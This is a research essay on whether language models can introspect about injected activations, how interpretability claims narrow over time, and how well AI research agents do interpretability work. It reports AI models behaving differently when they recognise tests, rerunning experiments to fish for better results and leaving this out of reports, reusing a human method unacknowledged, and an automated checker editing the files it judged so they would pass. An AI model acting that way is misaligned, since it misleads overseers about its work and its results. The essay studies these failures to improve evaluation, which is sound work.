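A prominent recent claim is that language models can introspect, and at least seven follow-up studies have examined it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when a researcher changes their activations. While adding a steering vector for a word such as "bread" to the residual stream, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

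A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, and reported the detection before writing the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey concluded that current models "possess some functional introspective awareness of their own internal states".

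"Introspective awareness" is a broad name for noticing an added vector, and Lindsey notes that each experiment used only one or a few prompt templates. The 20% figure comes from the best of many settings, and all the models came from one company. The evidence is causal, though, and has proper controls. The warning signs suggest that the ability will turn out to be several separate abilities, that success will depend heavily on the prompt and the injection, and that the result will carry over only partly to other models. Because the follow-up studies already exist, this is a check of whether the signs fit a case, not a real forecast.

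Later work replicated the finding that models can sometimes detect an injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, and neither made a false report in the control runs. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." If Qwen had access to the content of the injection, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer.

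Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, so the two abilities can change separately. Lindsey had already called detection more interesting than naming, since a model steered towards bread will tend to produce text about bread anyway.

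Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B that explain the split between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. This is the best support for the original claim, because detection worked with several prompts and produced no false reports. However, two of the seven prompts gave more false reports and fewer correct ones. One described what an injection might feel like, and the other didn't mention injections.

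In Lindsey's design, a model's "yes" could mean either "someone altered my activations" or "my current state is unusual", because both are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two with a third condition, which left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, the models could not distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

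Lederman and Mahowald found a related problem. At one of the better settings, injections made Qwen say in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as if it had hands, and agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so a tendency to say yes explains at most part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They say introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent something about its representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they became too large would pass the original test without any such representation. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the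 internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and doesn't just put the injected concept into words. The disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection. Lindsey's definition also required an internal representation of the state itself, and Lindsey acknowledges that the paper doesn't demonstrate one directly.

A model can fail to report an intervention that changes its activations or output probabilities. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to report interventions in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Their reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although a probe on the activations detected the interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. One Qwen model gave the same answer every time but was less confident in it after an intervention. Similarly, *Latent Introspection*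 (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection in words even though its output probabilities reflected it.

The size of Ferrara's models can't fully explain the result. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and asked the models which position had changed. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. Zou and colleagues had first chosen the best layer and strength and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately in a separate calibration. When they injected random directions of the same length, accuracy fell below chance. Whether a small model seems to introspect evidently depends heavily on what researchers inject and how they ask.

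Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard the locating task is. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training. Early in training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. After pretraining and the later training stages, the model reached 89.6%. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe got 37.2% right, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The architecture therefore spreads a trace of the change without any training, and a model that learns to read this trace doesn't need general access to its own computation.

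This result also qualifies a finding by Macar and colleagues. Their base model, which had only been pretrained, answered "yes" about as often without an injection as with one. In a series of OLMo snapshots, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Rubin and colleagues' base model had no such training and could still locate a disturbance. Answering "yes" or "no" correctly and saying where something changed seem to be different abilities.

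The surviving claim is that some language models, given a suitable prompt and injection, can report that their activations are unusual, and sometimes where, but name the cause much less reliably. The warning signs were accurate about the split and the sensitivity to details. They were less accurate about the range of models, since the result was first found in one company's closed models and has now been found in open models from several others. Most of the narrowing concerns the phrase "introspective awareness". Lindsey had described the ability as "highly unreliable" and listed anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and both statements have held up.

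### What researchers conclude from the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that, after more than a decade of excitement over interpretability findings, "none have stood the test of time". They think this was predictable because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, the model could have been far smaller. A short explanation leaves out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and the risks often lie in those cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into reverse engineering and instead study representations spread across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule.

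Taken literally, their statement about the record is too strong. The token-copying mechanism and the causal role of Othello-GPT's board have both survived years of testing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford writes that some findings have also had practical uses. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Claims from the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer can narrow too, as the one about the refusal direction did.

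The sceptics' point about compression is harder to answer. In the published dialogue on usefulness, a sceptic estimates that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% might then contain everything that makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. Another participant replies that the difference probably lies in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly, and doesn't think an explanation has to reach 99% to matter. The record gives much more support to the complaint that surviving findings explain little of a large model than to the complaint that no findings survive.

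In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team propose judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a goal that matters for safety. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations from few features. The team now thinks it learned little from this, and more from testing a prediction that probes built on those features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

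The main success Nanda's team describes is with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team notes that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. When a probe is used only to monitor for a property, researchers don't need to show that the model uses that property.

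Judged by usefulness, self-reports of injected concepts look unimpressive, because in both Ferrara's and Rubin's experiments a probe did better than asking the model. But tests of usefulness can mislead too. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark and fail against strategic deception. Steering results can also be ambiguous. Subtracting a vector might reveal how Sonnet behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it might cause some of the bad behaviour itself, and we can't tell which from the 8% alone.

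Joshi and colleagues take this objection further, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They think the probes built on sparse autoencoders failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that scoring interpretability against simpler methods favours whatever beats the benchmark and crowds out work that produces understanding. Nanda's team partly answers both criticisms. It accepts any specific, falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, including a prediction about how a model works, and thinks some researchers should continue with basic science.

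Joshi and colleagues want each paper to state the quantity it estimates, the interventions it allows, and the set of explanations that fit its evidence equally well. Their example is a variant of sparse autoencoders that learns from pairs of texts. A theorem guarantees that the method recovers separate concepts if the pairs vary enough. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them, and the researcher can learn this from the theorem before anyone relies on the result.

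However, such guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and the model, which may fail in deployment. Joshi and colleagues also admit that counterfactual guarantees are "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". A claim limited to what the evidence strictly identifies, such as a statement about one attention head on 200 template sentences, may be true but useless. A researcher who must decide this month whether to release a model will reasonably prefer a method that works on the available tests.

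They allow for this to some extent by matching the precision of a claim to its purpose. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only a representation that keeps the classes apart, while editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating the variable that carries it. On that view, an engineer can rely on a probe to detect tampering if it has worked on similar models and prompts. Relying on a model's own account of why it refused a request requires much stronger evidence than the experiments with injected concepts provide.

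## Results produced by AI research agents

An AI research agent uses the same probes, ablations and patches as a human researcher, so its claims can also narrow in number, scope and relation. They could narrow more than a human's because an agent can repeat an experiment until it gets a good result, and it has often read the paper whose finding it is supposed to test. But an agent can also run in minutes a control that would take a person an afternoon. Nobody has followed a set of agent-produced findings for long enough to see how many narrow, so the evidence comes from studies that grade agents' work soon after it is finished.

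### Agents and people on the same checklist

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. In ten of the agent projects, the agent had to replicate an established result, such as the IOI circuit, induction heads or modular addition. In the other ten, it had to investigate an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The human projects were the code repositories behind published research, including ROME and function vectors.

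A second agent, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, then ran the code and filled in yes-or-no checklists under three headings:

- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the researcher justifies the main choices, and whether the main results come with error bars or a significance test. For agents, it also covers whether they followed their instructions.
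- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs, and whether a fresh attempt gets results within 5% of the original ones.
- Generalizability covers whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one new input, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Both figures overstate the problems. The evaluator judged each project three times, and a single negative verdict counted as a failure. The code checks also penalised any block that crashed, although agents often fixed such errors a few blocks later. The 80% that failed on coherence all failed the same check, the one on error bars and significance.

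That check also separates agents from people most clearly. All 20 agent projects failed it, while 60% of the human projects passed. Across all the checks, the gap was small. The agents' replications passed 75.0% of them, their open-ended projects 75.7%, and the human projects 78.9%. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the agents' figures include checks on following instructions, which didn't apply to people, and the human projects had larger codebases, where more could break.

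Every generalizability failure was in a human project. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that people had written for one architecture. The agents' projects had no such failures, but this is weak evidence that their findings generalize, because the evaluator could try up to three new models or inputs and needed only one success.

Some agents made more serious mistakes than leaving out error bars. One computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and reported 0.66 where the full dataset gave 0.72. Another proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although ablating that circuit had less effect than ablating random parts of the model (0.73 times as much). The agent that replicated IOI wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's preference for the right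 name. The published averages imply that this replication was the only one of the 30 projects whose conclusions contradicted its recorded results.

### Remembering the answer

Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes draw such conclusions because they remember the published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues examined this possibility in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what every component does in six circuits from earlier papers, each with between 8 and 64 components. Two were for IOI, in different models. The others were for choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming the colour of an object and remembering which object is in which box.

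In each round the agent wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, or see which words a component's output makes more likely. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, then grouped the components by function. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human ones.

The agent's explanations were often close to the published ones but didn't consistently match them. A much simpler system, which wrote its explanations in a single pass from one fixed batch of experimental results, did about as well. Being able to design experiments therefore didn't consistently improve the agent's score. This may be partly because the scoring compares only the final explanations. The agent also tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which the simpler system couldn't do, but this testing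 didn't count toward its score.

Both systems may also have already known some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For the task with objects and boxes, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. Neither system mentioned recognising IOI while working on it, and most explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the problem.

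To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The stable accuracy before that point is ambiguous, because a system could achieve it either by recalling the answer or by detecting a pattern through the noise.

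An agent's replication of a famous finding is weaker evidence than a replication by someone who doesn't know the result. An agent that remembers "H is the mechanism for T" will tend to confirm it even if only a weaker version is true.

In one case, though, the agent's experiments helped narrow a human claim. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a previous-token head for IOI. The agent noticed that its experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran a larger test on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original label described the head's role on IOI prompts, so this result mainly limits the label's scope.

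### Explanations without a causal test

Agents are less likely to answer from memory when nobody has published the answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers derived from short programs, for tasks such as counting and sorting. The programs show what each of the 163 components in the circuits should do, and further training had made the weights look more like those of ordinary models. The researchers left out IOI because an agent might remember it.

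Their agent received a circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It observed each component, proposed a function and tested the proposal by ablation or patching, with up to three attempts. It then assigned the component to one of five types, described its function and worked out what the whole circuit does. Four models took turns as the agent:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
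|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components assigned to the right type | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (maximum 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Circuits with the right task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (maximum 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

Because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same type, an agent that always named that type would score 44% in the first row. All four models did better than that, but their descriptions were much less reliable than the types they named.

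The agents formed good hypotheses but had trouble testing them. In a hand-checked sample, nearly all the hypotheses from the three strongest models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only about half of its code ran. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude and 3 for GPT-5.4. An untested first guess was therefore often right, which makes it tempting to skip the test.

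Agents that are free to choose their own procedure sometimes skip causal interventions. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, was given 31 of the circuits with no prescribed steps. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as the structured agent did, so someone who saw only the answers couldn't have known that about half of the explanations lacked causal evidence.

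The 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 has a circuit for adding three numbers. Some of the circuit's ten components contain the answer in readable form, but ablating them makes little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had identified the most tasks on the small transformers, but here it got one component right and seven wrong, often because it treated a readable signal as a cause. Ten components is a small sample, but people make the same error when they infer that a model uses information because a probe can read it.

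### Features that respond to a concept but don't control it

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of evidence separately. Agents searched the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to find the one that best represents a given concept, such as cats, job postings or Portuguese text. Each agent wrote its own test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature. Ten agents worked on 20 concepts, with three independent runs each.

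One score, rank, compares how prominently the submitted feature responds to the concept with how prominently a feature chosen by experts does. The other two are

$$\text{selectivity} = 100\,(2A - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{steering} = 100 \times \frac{T_f - \max(T_{\text{base}}, T_{\text{random}})}{4}$$

with negative values counted as zero. A is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a text that expresses the concept than to a control text. Each T is an average rating, from 0 to 4, of how much the model's output expresses the concept: when steered with the feature (f), without steering (base), and when steered in a random direction.

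| Score | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that go with a concept (the bottom rung of the causal ladder), but their features had only about half as much effect on the output (the middle rung). During their search, the agents could only measure activations, not steer the model, whereas some of the experts' features came from public steering presets. The gap is therefore better evidence that activations predict steering poorly than that the agents judge causal evidence badly. The rank score also penalises useful alternatives. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature, but it got a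 rank score of 3.97 because the feature responds weakly.

Agents that ran the right control did not always read the result correctly. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats at 32.92. It then tried "copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it. Yet in one of its runs on Portuguese, Opus 5 submitted a feature that responded more strongly to its own English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese sentence (3.81). Another model, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded at 70.25 to a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed that response as negligible in its report.

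Newer models did slightly better on this benchmark. Opus 5 averaged 2.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.9 more than GPT-5.5, but neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs. None of these interpretability studies tested Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The studies' scores may soon be out of date, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

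### What agents leave out of their reports

Evidence from wider AI research covers some newer models and longer projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

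The reports made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would give them a higher score to report. Their transcripts show that they recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also explained in detail how the new methods worked, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work.

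The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its result. Astra scored highest among the AI agents by rebuilding part of that method without acknowledging it, so its higher score isn't evidence that it is better at inventing methods.

Agents can also exaggerate a negative result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses similar to those of the original researchers. It then tested them on small datasets that it had built by hand or generated, and presented their failure as a substantial finding. The original researchers rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and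 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost all the same faults.

A negative claim can narrow like any other, for example from "the model has no circuit for T" to "our search was too small to find one". When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agent mostly added caveats without changing the experiment. The caveats bring the wording closer to the evidence and would count as an improvement in an audit of wording, but the reader learns nothing more about the hypothesis.

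### The best of three runs

Rerunning an experiment and reporting the best result changes what a passed test means. In the earlier calculation, 20% of strong claims were true as stated, and a lenient test passed 90% of these and 50% of the weaker ones, so 31% of the claims that passed were true as stated. Now suppose an agent runs the test three times, independently, and reports a pass if any run succeeds. A weaker claim fails all three runs only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so 87.5% of the weaker claims now pass. True claims gain much less, because most of them passed already. The odds become

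$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{1-0.1^3}{1-0.5^3} = 0.25\times\frac{0.999}{0.875} \approx 0.285$$

or about 22%. With ten runs the share falls to practically 20%, so that passing the test tells the reader nothing. The table adds the strict test, which passes only 10% of the weaker claims, and a rule that counts a pass only if all three runs succeed:

| What the agent reports | True among those that pass, lenient test | True among those that pass, strict test |
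|---|---|---|
| A single run | 31% | 69% |
| The best of three runs | 22% | 48% |
| A pass only if all three succeed | 59% | 99% |

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a weaker claim passes every time for the same reason, neither picking the best run nor requiring three passes makes much difference. The 22% applies best where results vary by chance, as in Epoch AI's training runs. It would be too high if agents tested less promising ideas because experiments take little effort, since the starting share would then fall. With a starting share of 10% instead of 20%, only 11% of the claims that pass on the best of three runs would be true as stated.

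Haklay and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of run can matter when an agent groups a circuit's components. To score a grouping without using the human answer, the researchers swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed. The swap should make little difference if the two heads do the same job. A grouping scores close to 1 if heads are much more interchangeable within their group than outside it, and below 0 if they are less so. For the acronym circuit, the agent's 15 groupings averaged −0.02 and the best scored 0.30, while the human grouping scored 0.16. Haklay and colleagues report both the agent's average and its best score, but reporting only the best would have made the agent appear to outperform the experts.

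They suggest using this score to choose among an agent's runs. This is reasonable if the researcher doesn't also cite the highest score as evidence, because selection inflates it, as it does the largest of many measured effects. Blind peer review allows the same kind of selection between papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many agent-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

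### Agents as checkers

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with Claude. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof of an exact statement, so later tests cannot reduce the result to a weaker version.

No program can check "H is the mechanism for T" in this way, but agents can check much of what such a claim depends on. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts used the same checklists as the evaluating agent and found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The agent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. It usually took less than half an hour to evaluate a project done by an agent and about an hour for one done by people, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average. The full version of the agent, which could run the code, agreed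 with the experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read the report, or the report and the code.

Some of the 51 came from different readings of the checklist rather than clear oversights. For example, the agent and the experts agreed on whether repeated code was redundant in only 30% to 40% of projects. Only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts were authors of the study. Still, they rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, and many of the problems were concrete. In two human repositories, the agent found that scripts for some published experiments were missing and that one notebook could not be opened.

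Finding the 20 problems that only people caught often required understanding what a number was supposed to mean. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, an agent reported a neuron's effect as 0.13 for the whole task, but an expert noticed that the figure came from the translation part alone.

An automated checker can also be too lenient. Bai and colleagues observed that theirs tended to avoid negative verdicts and used ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass. In early trials it sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, until the researchers restricted its access. If the same model does the research and the checking, it may also miss the same errors in both. Barez and colleagues warn that one model explaining thousands of features can repeat a systematic mistake in all of them, whereas human researchers' mistakes are more independent.

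Their proposed safeguards address this fairly directly. Researchers would repeat each analysis with different models, test some of the explanations by patching, and have experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations the automated checks had flagged. They would also plant misleading activation patterns to see whether the system misinterprets them, and measure its error rate on components whose function is known. Khan and colleagues' small transformers would suit that last test.

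AI agents would help most by running experiments that people tend to skip because they take too long. An agent could search for a second circuit while penalising reuse of the first, repeat the analysis on five models and several kinds of prompt, try three forms of ablation, and run everything again on networks with random weights. These tests are strict, and in the calculation above, even the best of three runs of a strict test is better evidence than the only run of a lenient one.

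How much an agent's claim narrows probably depends more on the agent's procedure than on its being an agent. If the agent chose its own tests and reported only a final explanation, the claim is likely to narrow more than one in a comparable human paper, starting with its causal part. It is likely to narrow less if the agent had to look for rival mechanisms and the report includes every run, even failed ones. Readers can quickly tell these cases apart by checking the logs, which record how many runs preceded the reported one and whether the agent ever intervened on the model.
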